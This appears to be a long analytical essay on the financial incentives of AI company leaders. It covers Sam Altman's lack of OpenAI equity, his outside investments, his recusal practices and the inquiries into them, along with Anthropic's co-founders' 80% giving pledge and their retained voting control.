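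The waiver also means that Altman would lose little money by keeping his promises. When Vanity Fair asked what would happen if OpenAI missed its profit targets and its shares fell after a listing, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot," and added that OpenAI was ready to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Having little to lose makes him easier to believe, but it also makes his words weaker evidence of willingness to make a sacrifice than the same words from a founder with $80 billion in shares.

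### The case for taking shares

Economists have a standard argument for giving managers shares. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers a manager who can spend the company's money on things they enjoy. A manager who owns a fraction α of the company bears only that fraction of the cost, so they will want any benefit whose value to them, *b*, is greater than α*c*, where *c* is its cost to the company. A sole owner (α = 1) will want only benefits worth more to them than the full cost, while a manager with 5% will want a $1 million luxury that is worth just over $50,000 to them.

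A manager who holds no equity (α = 0) loses nothing as an owner, however much the company spends. The paper's examples of benefits a manager might take include a bigger computer than the business needs and supplies bought from friends, and both fit an AI company fairly well. A chief executive who loves building huge data centres might spend too much of the shareholders' money on them, and one who has money in a supplier might buy too much from it. Shareholders who expect this will pay less for the shares or spend money on supervision. Jensen and Meckling called these losses agency costs and argued that they grow as the manager's share falls.

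A stake in OpenAI could help in a hypothetical deal that would cost the company $1 billion and add $50 million to the value of its chief executive's outside investments. A chief executive with 7% of OpenAI would lose $70 million on those shares and be $20 million worse off overall, while one with no shares would be $50 million better off. Altman does have large outside investments, so this is a serious argument for anyone who owns part of OpenAI.

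The argument is much weaker for everyone else. Jensen and Meckling wanted to align managers with shareholders, who bear little of the harm that a dangerous model could do to other people. Giving Altman a large stake would make him care more about wasted money, but also more about revenue lost through a delay. It would also give him a reason to avoid a disaster, though the bank chiefs of 2008 had the same reason and didn't avoid one.

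OpenAI also differs from the companies in the model because profit is not supposed to be its highest aim. According to the 2024 tax form, its for-profit subsidiaries had to put the charity's purposes ahead of maximising profits. OpenAI reorganised in 2025, but Altman still says that the nonprofit governs the company and that the mission comes first. If the chief executive's job is to serve that mission, shares reward him for serving shareholders instead. Jensen and Meckling's reasoning would then support paying him for progress on the mission, but nobody knows how to measure that progress.

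The argument for shares that matters to the public is that they make a leader's interests visible. Anyone can multiply a founder's published stake by the share price to see roughly what a delay would cost the founder. There is no similar calculation for Altman. Boards of listed companies usually restrict top executives' outside investments and pay them in equity, Business Today notes, whereas much of Altman's wealth is in other companies and his interests are harder to follow. Some of the directors who voted to dismiss him in November 2023 felt they couldn't assess how he might personally gain from deals he was making for OpenAI, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Business Today summarised.

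Altman's complaint about trust is a version of this argument. People expect founders to want money, and when a founder says he doesn't, they suspect a hidden motive. If Altman held 7% of OpenAI, postponing its stock-market listing for safety would have put a great deal of his own money at risk, giving sceptics more reason to accept his explanation.

But if OpenAI gave Altman shares, he would still have his outside investments and his wish to leave a mark, and he would also have a strong new reason to want a high share price. Observers could calculate that one motive but would still have to guess at the rest. They would learn more if he published a full list of what he owns, which he could do without being granted any shares.

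The size of the stake matters too. If the purpose is to look like a normal founder, a small grant might be enough, while a 7% stake would now be worth $87.5 billion, about 28 times Altman's estimated fortune. He may sincerely believe that equity would have made people trust him more, but that belief is also very convenient for someone who might still receive some. The studies of self-serving judgement give reason for caution about it.

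Power and reputation are harder to deal with, because a leader can gain them by moving fast whether or not he owns shares. The head of the company with the leading model gets meetings with presidents, attracts the best researchers and has a good chance of being remembered as the person who built the technology. After a long delay, a rival could get these rewards instead. They may well matter more than another few billion dollars to somebody who already has as much money as he wants, and Altman has more or less said so.

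Motives other than money don't always favour speed. After a serious accident, a leader could face strict regulation and lose his job and the reputation he cares about. But a large shareholder would have similar reasons for caution, and in both cases the leader may not believe that the accident will happen. Holding no equity still seems better for safety than holding a large stake, which would give Altman a financial reason to hurry on top of his ambition. But it is weak evidence that he will wait if OpenAI would lose its lead by doing so.

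### Testing the waiver

The waiver removes almost all of Altman's direct exposure to OpenAI's value. He still has a financial interest in the company's decisions because the waiver doesn't cover his investments in other companies, which might rise in value when OpenAI does well or buys from those companies.

Altman's lack of equity is also easy to undo. It doesn't seem to rest on any written promise. The compensation committee of the nonprofit's board has set his pay in the past, and a similar committee could approve a grant if he wanted one. The reports from 2024 suggest that the company was at least willing to discuss it. Altman also keeps saying in public that he should have taken equity, which makes a later grant easier to explain, whatever his reason for saying it.

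The chance of a future grant could affect Altman's incentives now. If he thinks he has a 25% chance of one day receiving 2% of the company, his expected stake is 0.5%, which is more than the roughly 0.3% that Jensen and Murphy estimated for ordinary chief executives. The incentive also depends on the form of the grant. A gift of shares would be worth more if OpenAI's value rose beforehand. With options, he would do better if the value were low when he received them, because that would usually mean a lower exercise price. Nobody outside the company knows whether he expects either kind of grant.

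Outsiders might not learn of an equity grant to Altman for some time. He signed OpenAI's tax form for 2024 on 17 November 2025. If OpenAI keeps to that timetable, its form for 2026 will appear in late 2027, and it may show only how many people received equity pay, without naming them. A listed company would have to publish its chief executive's pay every year, but OpenAI hasn't listed yet.

Altman gave up less control than it might seem by holding no equity. The board dismissed him in November 2023, and he later said that it "did have all of the power there", according to NBC Connecticut's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman opens up about being fired by the board*. The article attributes this partly to his lack of ownership, which is doubtful because Microsoft had a $10 billion investment deal with the for-profit arm and still had no board seat and no say in the dismissal. The power belonged to the nonprofit's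 directors, and equity of the kind employees held would probably not have protected him. He was back in the job within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, so his influence evidently didn't depend on owning shares.

Nobody could legally hold Altman to his waiver if he and the board agreed on a stake. The board could refuse, and after a listing investors could complain about the size of a grant.

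## Investments outside the company, and recusal

Altman can profit from OpenAI's decisions without owning any of OpenAI, because he owns parts of companies that do business with it. For example, someone who owns 10% of a supplier gains $20 million from a contract that adds $200 million to the supplier's value, even if the contract is bad for the buyer.

A contract can raise a start-up's value by far more than the customer pays. Investors in a company with no revenue are guessing how it will do, and a famous customer gives them a reason to raise their estimates.

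### Helion

Altman's largest known holding is in Helion, a company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. Nobody has yet shown that fusion can produce power commercially. He has owned shares since 2014, according to an April 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that Mint republished as *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests*, though he testified that he first invested in 2015. In 2021 he invested another $375 million, his largest single investment at that time.

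A funding round announced in January 2025 valued Helion at $5.4 billion. Altman had asked SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, to join the round while SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. SoftBank agreed, and its chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits, but it also had an obvious reason to please Altman, since he ran OpenAI. Recusal at OpenAI could not have dealt with this, because OpenAI had no decision to make about SoftBank's investment in Helion.

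Helion later began running short of cash. It had missed its 2024 target for a machine that would produce more electricity than it consumed, although it said the machine had reached technical milestones. Altman proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion's next funding round, at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous one. His own stake, worth about $1.65 billion at the old valuation, would have been worth more than $10 billion at the new one if he had kept all his shares. That paper gain of nearly $9 billion would have equaled about 1% of OpenAI's value at the time.

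The proposal unnerved some OpenAI employees who knew about it. Staff who considered it doubted that Helion's technology would work, and the investment offered OpenAI no immediate benefit. Some employees stayed out of a Slack channel set up to discuss it because they worried that their messages might end up in court.

OpenAI refused to invest in Helion, but it signed an agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035. Helion cited that agreement in talks with investors. Helion then sought a smaller sum, $250 million, at a valuation of $15 billion. The lead investor was Thrive Capital, which is also a large investor in OpenAI.

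Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷*, a hostile article relaying later Journal reporting, values Helion at $15.5 billion after Thrive's investment and Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more. Ámbito's *¿Quién es el cofundador de OpenAI que debutó en la lista Forbes* reports that Forbes valued his whole fortune in September at $3.3 billion, less than that stake alone. Forbes may have discounted Helion's price because the company has no revenue, or subtracted Altman's debts. The true figure is uncertain, but Helion is probably the largest part of his wealth.

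Altman says he recused himself. He also left Helion's board in March 2026, and wrote at the time that he would keep a financial interest and stay out of negotiations, according to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board*. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*.

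The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that it turned down the investment even though its chief executive wanted the deal and stood to make billions from it. The electricity agreement is harder to judge. OpenAI needs a great deal of power, and a right to buy may cost it little if Helion never delivers. But the agreement helped Helion raise money at almost three times its previous valuation.

### The portfolio shown in court

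Altman built up stakes in hundreds of start-ups, many of them while he ran Y Combinator. Some of their values became public in May 2026, during a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another OpenAI co-founder, sought $150 billion in damages and Altman's removal. Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The main ones appear below, with end-of-2025 values from The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms* and, for Helion, from GeekWire.

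| Company | Business | Altman's stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helion | Fusion power | About $1.65 billion, roughly a third of the company |
| Stripe | Payments software | $633 million |
| Retro Biosciences | Anti-ageing drugs | $258 million |
| Cerebras | AI chips | $3.2 million |
| Reddit | Online forums | None left (over $600 million on its first day of trading in 2024) |

The other four were Lattice, Humane, Software Applications and Formation Bio.

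The size of OpenAI's contract with a company is a poor guide to the size of Altman's conflict of interest. OpenAI has a $10 billion computing deal with Cerebras, but Altman's stake there would be worth only about $20 million, well under 1% of his fortune, even if it has grown more than sixfold, as Wallstreetcn reports. He has the most to gain from Helion, yet OpenAI had never bought power from it when he testified.

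Reddit is a more serious case than Cerebras. Altman helped negotiate a deal, worth $200 million according to GeekWire, for OpenAI to use Reddit's data. OpenAI announced it in May 2024, about two months after Reddit's shares began trading. If he still held all his shares, each 1% rise in the price was worth about $6 million to him. He testified that the deal grew out of mediation under threat of legal action, that the board asked him to take part because he had the most context, and that the board would approve any final terms. He called this "a well-discussed standard corporate recusal", though most people would probably not call it recusal when he took part in the negotiations.

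The list left out companies that had only discussed a deal with OpenAI. Mint reports that in the summer of 2025 Altman proposed that OpenAI buy or take control of Stoke Space, a rocket company, and build data centres in space with it. His husband had invested in Stoke through Hydrazine, which is now their family office. People close to OpenAI said in December that the talks were no longer active, but the two companies were still discussing a rocket-launch agreement in 2026. OpenAI has also invested in Merge Labs, a company Altman helped start that is developing a way to connect brains to computers. He sits on its board but owns no equity in it, according to his spokesperson, so any conflict there has more to do with his ambitions than with his finances.

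Altman has also used start-up shares as collateral for a line of credit from JPMorgan, which he uses to invest in other companies. Borrowing magnifies gains and losses. For example, if someone has $3 billion of shares and $1 billion of debt, a 10% fall in the shares cuts their $2 billion net worth by 15%. A lender may also demand repayment or more collateral when share prices fall. The size of Altman's debt isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much pressure it puts on him.

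The jury rejected Musk's suit because he had filed it too late, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026). The verdict therefore didn't settle whether Altman had engaged in self-dealing or whether any of this had harmed OpenAI. But the trial did produce sworn testimony and dated valuations, which are better evidence than anonymous accounts in the press.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund and what the board knew

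Directors can ask a chief executive to step aside from a decision only if they know about the conflict of interest. Some of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his conflicts. One dispute concerned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies.

The OpenAI Startup Fund started in 2021 with $175 million from OpenAI's partners, including Microsoft, and none from OpenAI itself. OpenAI marketed the fund much like a company's in-house investment arm, but Altman legally owned it, raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024). Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss him, said in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that he had not told the board he owned the fund.

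OpenAI said that Altman had no financial interest in the fund and that the arrangement was temporary, ThePrint reported. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*, OpenAI said that putting the fund under his legal control had been the quickest way to get it running. Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund since 2021, took control in March 2024. By then the fund had more than $325 million in gross assets.

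Someone can own a fund in this sense without profiting from it. In a typical venture fund, outside investors supply most of the money and a general partner decides where it goes. The general partner normally takes a share of the profits, but its owner can agree to forgo that share. OpenAI's account is therefore plausible, though outsiders would need to see the fund's contracts to confirm it. Even if Altman earned nothing, he controlled which start-ups received the money. If Toner is right, the directors couldn't supervise how he used that control because they didn't know he had it.

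The board that took over after Altman's return said it had created an audit committee to review conflicts involving directors and officers, including him. It also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy but never published the details. If Taylor's testimony is accurate, the new directors seem to know much more about Altman's holdings than the old ones did. The public still can't tell what the policy requires of him, or whether he followed it when he proposed the Helion investment.

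### Official inquiries

The House Oversight Committee (2026) told Altman in a letter on 8 May that it was investigating whether executives use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of companies they have stakes in. It asked for a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee, along with every conflict-of-interest policy the company had ever had, by 22 May.

A few days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to examine Altman's conflicts before OpenAI listed its shares. They argued that his interests align only loosely with the company's performance because he has no direct equity. The SEC declined to comment. A group of 42 attorneys general is also investigating OpenAI, but over user safety, data practices and child protection, according to Stan's *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*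 (2026).

By December 2026, there was no public sign that the committee or the SEC had reached a conclusion about Altman's investments. Politics may have helped prompt the inquiries. According to Hindustan Times, the committee's chairman, James Comer, had supported Musk's work for the government, and Musk owns a rival AI company. But the requests were reasonable whatever the motive, and publishing the conflict policy would have answered much of the committee's letter.

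A stock-market listing would force OpenAI to disclose more, because a prospectus has to describe conflicts of interest. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI confidentially filed a draft prospectus in June. In September, Altman postponed the listing beyond 2026, according to Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026). The public will therefore wait longer for an official account of his conflicts.

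### What recusal leaves in place

Altman told Musk's lawyer that his recusal from Helion's dealings with OpenAI covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." Under this narrow definition, he can still suggest a deal, argue for it and choose when to raise it. He testified that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and had vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement in 2024, and Altman did not sign it.

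Altman may well have believed what he told the board, since he had put hundreds of millions of dollars of his own money into Helion. But a person who owns a third of a company is badly placed to assess it, and the experiments on self-serving judgement suggest that he wouldn't notice his own bias. Even if he leaves the room before the vote, the people who stay have already heard his opinion and may be influenced by it.

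Choosing which deals the board considers can matter as much as voting on them. Suppose a company needs electricity and could sign with one of three suppliers, whose contracts would be worth $100 million, $80 million and $20 million to the company. The chief executive owns part of the third supplier. If he proposes only that contract and then leaves the room, an honest board may approve it, because $20 million is better than nothing. The company ends up $80 million worse off than it would have been with the best contract, even though nobody with a conflict voted. There is no evidence that OpenAI passed over a better supplier in this way, but recusal from only the final decision would not prevent it.

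Recusal from deals with Helion also doesn't cover deals with Helion's competitors. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, and until March 2026 he did so while chairing Helion's board. Any OpenAI decision about buying power from another supplier could affect how much it later wants from Helion. To avoid the conflict completely, he would have to stay out of energy purchasing, which would be difficult for the head of a company that needs so much electricity.

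The people who decide in his place mostly work for him. They know what he wants, and he can influence their careers. OpenAI's refusal to invest in Helion shows that they can still say no. But the employees who avoided the Slack channel were presumably among the more worried, so their absence may have made the discussion more favourable to Helion.

Some of those people may also share Altman's financial interests. Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the House Oversight Committee's letter. The direct stakes are probably too small to matter. Ámbito reports that Brockman's investments in Cerebras, Helion and CoreWeave, a computing company, come to less than $5 million, while he owns a little under 3% of OpenAI. If OpenAI lost $500 million on a bad investment, his share of the loss would be nearly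 $15 million. His interest in the family fund is harder to assess because the letter doesn't give its value.

A stricter recusal would bar the chief executive from proposing the deal or discussing it with staff, and require someone who doesn't report to him to compare the alternatives. Even that would do little about decisions that affect the value of everything he owns.

### How outside stakes could affect safety

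The documented conflicts all concern business deals. None of the reports or testimony described here shows Altman's investments affecting a decision to release a model, pause training or change a safety policy.

Some of Altman's holdings would probably gain if companies built AI faster. More data centres would need more electricity and chips, which would help Helion and Cerebras. Better models might help Retro Biosciences and Formation Bio develop drugs. A long slowdown could reduce the value of all four. If it cut Helion's value by 20%, a $4.1 billion stake would lose $820 million, a large loss even for Altman. His equity waiver therefore doesn't make him financially indifferent to the pace of AI.

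But this incentive is much weaker than the one a large stake in OpenAI would create. If Helion became worthless, Altman would lose about $4.1 billion. If he owned 7% of OpenAI, he would lose slightly more than that from a 5% fall in the company's value. Helion's value also depends mainly on whether its technology works, and its agreement with OpenAI runs to 2035, so holding back a model for a few months would probably have little effect on Helion's value.

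The two kinds of stake also create different incentives. If OpenAI pauses and a rival takes its customers, OpenAI's shareholders lose money, but an energy company's shareholders may not, because the rival needs electricity too. Altman's outside investments therefore give him little financial reason to oppose a pause by OpenAI alone, but more reason to oppose an industry-wide slowdown, such as a legal limit on training large models or building data centres. Recusal is of little use in that case, because the head of a leading AI company can hardly decline to answer when governments ask what the rules should be.

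## Pledging equity while keeping votes: Anthropic's co-founders

Unlike Altman, who gains almost nothing directly when OpenAI's value rises, each of Anthropic's seven co-founders loses a great deal on paper if a delay lowers the company's share price. They say they will give away most of their shares, but they have arranged the company's voting rights so that they will keep control when they do.

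### From a student pledge to a prospectus

Dario Amodei made his first giving pledge in 2010. While still a student, he became the 43rd member of Giving What We Can, whose members promise at least a tenth of their earnings to the causes they think do the most good, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026). At least 50 current and former Anthropic employees have made the same promise, including the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark. KSL reported that Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, remembers sharing a car with Amodei when both were doctoral students and discussing which charities could do the most good.

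Amodei set out the 80% pledge in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports his argument that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to address its economic consequences. He was worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Inequality is a different problem from bias in safety decisions, so it's a little unfair to judge the pledge only by whether it reduces that bias.

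The pledge appears again in the prospectus Anthropic published on 26 October, before its stock-market listing. Each co-founder has promised "to dedicate 80% of their personal equity in Anthropic to philanthropic causes", Sataua reported. But Anthropic also tells investors there that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and are not legally binding, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). The founders haven't decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom.

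Lawyers word prospectuses cautiously because investors can sue over misleading statements, so the wording is poor evidence that the founders are wavering on their pledges. But it means any of them could lawfully keep all their equity.

### What each founder owns and has promised

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering, about 1.4% of their holding. Those shares would have raised $250 million at $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic had advertised to investors. At $83, each founder received about $280 million before fees.

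The share counts below come from Financial Express. The last two columns multiply the remaining shares by $83 and take 80% of the result.

| Founder | Shares before the sale | Shares after | Value at $83 | 80% of the value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | 240,637,980 | 237,259,602 | $19.7 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | 241,408,940 | 238,030,562 | $19.8 billion | $15.8 billion |
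| Tom Brown | 244,173,040 | 240,794,662 | $20.0 billion | $16.0 billion |
| Jack Clark | 242,271,840 | 238,893,462 | $19.8 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | 242,351,170 | 238,972,792 | $19.8 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | 243,383,850 | 240,005,472 | $19.9 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Christopher Olah | 242,882,420 | 239,504,042 | $19.9 billion | $15.9 billion |

These values are slightly too high because each holding includes about 2.2 million options, which the founders would have to pay to turn into shares. The Associated Press valued the seven pledges at $112 billion in total, which is 80% of about 1.69 billion shares at the offer price.

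Because the founders pledged a percentage of their shares, the pledge's dollar value changes with the share price. Sataua calculated that 80% of their shares was worth about $79 billion in October, at the latest private price. Less than four weeks later, it was worth $112 billion. The 20% that the founders plan to keep grew at the same rate, to about $4 billion per founder.

A pledge to donate everything above a fixed amount would have capped what the founders keep. Toby Ord, who co-founded Giving What We Can, promised to donate everything he earned above £20,000 a year, according to Takvim, so he gained nothing personally from income beyond that limit. A founder who gives exactly 80% still keeps 20 cents of every dollar their shares gain in value.

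The founders can't sell most of their remaining shares yet. They agreed to a lock-up that lasts 365 days from 18 November but could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its third-quarter 2027 results. Canelakes reported that some of the shares become eligible for release after about 180 days. The founders will therefore probably make many of the next year's safety decisions while still owning nearly everything they have promised to give away.

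Anthropic has two giving programmes separate from the founders' pledge. It matches employees' gifts of shares, three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. It has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the company decides how to spend the money, as a Cornell University researcher pointed out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Unlike an ordinary charitable foundation, the fund doesn't have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns.

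### Votes that don't depend on shares

Shareholders who give away shares normally lose the votes attached to them. Anthropic's founders will keep most of their votes through a special share, Class F, which has 50.1% of the votes. The share has no economic rights, so it pays no dividends, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It belongs to Founder LLC, whose only initial members are the seven founders.

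The Straits Times, citing a September draft of the prospectus, reported that each founder has one vote in Founder LLC and the majority decides how to cast the Class F share. Any four founders who agree can outvote the other three and all outside shareholders combined. Amodei, the chief executive, can't do this alone. That spreads power more widely than at SpaceX, where Musk has most of it, but it still leaves control with a few people who have worked together for years.

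The founders also own Class A shares, the kind the public can buy. Class A has the remaining 49.9% of the votes, and each founder owns about 3.2% of it, which gives each another 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the votes, although they own only about 9% of the company. This is partly because large investors such as Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote.

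UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report on the prospectus, states that the founders' votes don't depend on their economic stake and won't be diluted. Their share of the votes therefore stays at 50.1% when they give shares away or Anthropic issues new ones.

But to stay in Founder LLC, founders must keep at least 2% of the Class A shares they held at the listing, according to Sataua. The rule almost certainly applies to each founder separately, because Sataua describes it in terms of a single co-founder, and The Straits Times lists selling too many shares among the reasons an individual could lose membership.

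Amodei's 2% minimum is about 4.7 million shares, worth roughly $394 million at the offer price. If he fulfilled his pledge, he would still own ten times that minimum. If four founders each kept only the minimum, they would together own about 0.1% of Anthropic and could still cast 50.1% of the votes. The rule also gives founders a reason not to donate everything, since anyone who did would lose their seat.

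Founder LLC's power has limits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and Founder LLC's special votes start to expire when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that Mann isn't one of the seven founders in Founder LLC, though Anthropic says it is "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

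Amodei also holds proxies to vote 4.6 million shares in donor-advised funds. Two charities own these shares, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. They make up about 2% of the shares he votes, so they add very little to his power while the Class F share exists. But if the founders gave away 80% of their shares on the same terms, they would keep those votes even after Founder LLC's special power expired.

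Anthropic planned to issue a separate class of shares, Class E, to employees other than the co-founders. These shares would carry votes on certain limited matters and no economic rights. According to thezvi, the votes are almost entirely proportional to the number of shares each employee has pledged to charity.

Class E votes are unlikely to be much of a check on the founders, though they could give power to employees who care less about getting rich. The people with the most shares to pledge are likely to be early employees, who probably share many of the founders' views. They also have a reason to want a high share price, because it would make their gifts larger.

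### How much the pledge weakens the incentive

Whether the pledge makes a founder less reluctant to delay a release depends on how much the founder cares about the money going to charity. Suppose the founder owns a stake *s* and will give away a fraction *p* of it. When the stake loses a dollar, the founder personally loses 1 − *p* of that dollar and the charities lose *p*. If the founder values a dollar given at *α* times a dollar kept, the exposure the founder feels is:

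*s* × [(1 − *p*) + *αp*]

(Here *α* measures how much the founder values giving. In Jensen and Meckling's model it was the fraction of the company that a manager owned.)

Amodei's 237.3 million shares were worth $19.7 billion at $83, so a 5% fall in the price would reduce their value by about $0.98 billion. The table shows how large that loss would feel to someone with his holding who planned to give away 80%. The table is illustrative because nobody has measured *α* for any of the founders.

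| Value of a dollar given (*α*) | Felt loss from a 5% fall |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (doesn't care about the gift) | $0.20 billion |
| 0.5 (cares half as much) | $0.59 billion |
| 1 (cares equally) | $0.98 billion |

At *α* = 1, the pledge has no effect on the incentive. A founder who would rather give money to charity than spend it on themselves could have an *α* above 1. At *α* = 2, the 5% fall would feel like a loss of $1.77 billion, so a high share price would matter more to this founder than to one who planned to keep everything.

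Sincere founders probably have a fairly high *α*. They promised 80% voluntarily, and people who choose to give money away usually think it will do more good elsewhere than in their own account. A founder who secretly didn't care about charity would have a low *α*, but would also have a strong reason to cancel the pledge, which they can legally do.

The pledge would therefore reduce the incentive most for someone who doesn't care about the gift but makes it anyway, perhaps out of a sense of duty or because breaking such a public promise would be very embarrassing. But if the founders mean what they say about charity, the pledge probably reduces their bias by much less than 80%.

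Even a founder with no shares could want a high share price if they care about giving, because the Public Benefit Fund holds charitable money that was never the founders' own. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, so a 5% fall would cost it $3.5 billion, more than three times what Amodei would lose. The board may also add 2% of Anthropic to the fund each time the company's value rises by 50% from a baseline, and each addition would be worth tens of billions of dollars.

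An important counterargument is that a founder who cares enough about strangers to give them money presumably also cares about not harming them. In the invented example earlier, waiting made a leader with a 2% stake $400 million worse off and everyone else about $80 billion better off. The leader would choose to wait if they valued a dollar to other people at more than about half a cent to themselves. By that reasoning, almost any real concern for others should outweigh the money.

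This works only if the leader judges the danger correctly. The example assumed a 1% chance of an accident. If the chance were below about 0.24%, delay would cost society as a whole more than the expected damage. A generous founder who convinced themselves that the chance was 0.2% would therefore release the model with a clear conscience. The experiments on self-serving judgement give good reason to worry about such errors, and wanting the money for charity doesn't obviously prevent them.

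### Whether donors take bigger risks

A pledge could also make a founder more willing to take risks with the company. Most people value an extra dollar less as they get richer. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which doubling a person's wealth adds the same satisfaction whether they start with $1 million or $1 billion.

Donors may have reason to think differently. If a charity can treat one patient for $1,000, another $1,000 treats a second patient, who matters as much as the first. A donor who accepts this might value every dollar equally and care only about the average result of a gamble.

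A donor who values each dollar equally would accept a gamble with an even chance of multiplying their wealth by 2.2 or by 0.4, because it increases their wealth by 30% on average. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse it, because the average change in the logarithm of their wealth is ½(ln 2.2 + ln 0.4), or about −0.06, which is as bad as losing 6% of their wealth for certain.

The difference grows if people repeat the gamble. After staking everything in each of ten rounds, the donor would have, on average, nearly 14 times the starting amount. But this average depends on a few enormous wins. About 62% of the time, the donor would end up with less than at the start.

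Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the best-known supporters of earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate more. In a 2022 podcast interview, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that someone trying to do the most good should be neutral about risk. Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would, with some caveats, and that he would keep playing. The average outcome improves by 2% each round, but the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about 0.1%.

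FTX collapsed later that year, and Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. His case shows that a person can sincerely hold this view while running a large company. It doesn't show that giving pledges lead to recklessness, because most people who make them never do anything like what he did.

Bankman-Fried is a weak comparison for Anthropic's founders. His crime was taking customers' money, which would have been wrong whatever his views on risk. There is no evidence that Anthropic's founders have done anything similar or share his enthusiasm for gambles that could end the world. Amodei wrote a long essay about the dangers of AI, and Anthropic has limited access to at least one powerful model for safety reasons. Bankman-Fried also had far more personal control over his company than any one founder has over Anthropic.

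The argument for valuing every dollar equally also gets weaker as the sums grow. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of global health and AI safety work, has directed about $8 billion since 2014, KSL reported. The founders' pledges come to about 14 times as much. The founders would probably fund the best projects first, so their last billion would do less good than their first. Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches donors with scientific projects, told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

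The value of the founders' gifts would also depend on Anthropic's share price, as would that of gifts from its employees and the Public Benefit Fund. If the price collapsed, charities that relied on these donors would lose money from all of them at once. A thoughtful donor whose causes are this exposed should be more cautious than someone who gives a tiny part of what a cause receives. The theory therefore gives some reason to worry about founders who expect to give a lot away, but less than Bankman-Fried's example might suggest.

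### The founders' case and the critics' replies

The best argument for letting the founders keep their votes is that investors could otherwise outvote them and press the company to move faster. Without the Class F share, the founders would have about 22% of the votes, or less than 5% if they also donated 80% of their shares without keeping proxies. Most of the votes would then belong to investors, who generally plan to keep whatever they earn. Two people cited by Weinberg and Pau (2026) in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* said Anthropic wanted to protect the founders from outside shareholder pressure.

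Someone who cares about safety could reasonably prefer that the votes be held by a founder who has promised to give away most of the gains, rather than by a fund manager who has promised nothing. But the votes would protect the founders from other shareholders whether they chose to be cautious or to rush, so a lot depends on their judgement.

In its draft prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have studied AI risk for longer than most investors, so this may well be true. But people who wanted to keep control would say the same, and the founders are poorly placed to judge the claim impartially.

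Critics object that ordinary shareholders get "zero voice" in how Anthropic is run, so they must trust the seven founders to always do right by humanity (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). "Zero voice" is an exaggeration, because Class A shares carry votes that could decide a matter if the members of Founder LLC failed to agree on how to cast theirs. But outside shareholders can't win a general vote against four determined founders, and people who own no shares have even less say.

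Jensen and Meckling's worry about careless spending would also apply to a founder who had gone down to the 2% minimum and so owned only about 0.027% of Anthropic. But a founder with such a small stake would lose little money by being cautious, so this is a bigger problem for investors than for people concerned about unsafe releases.

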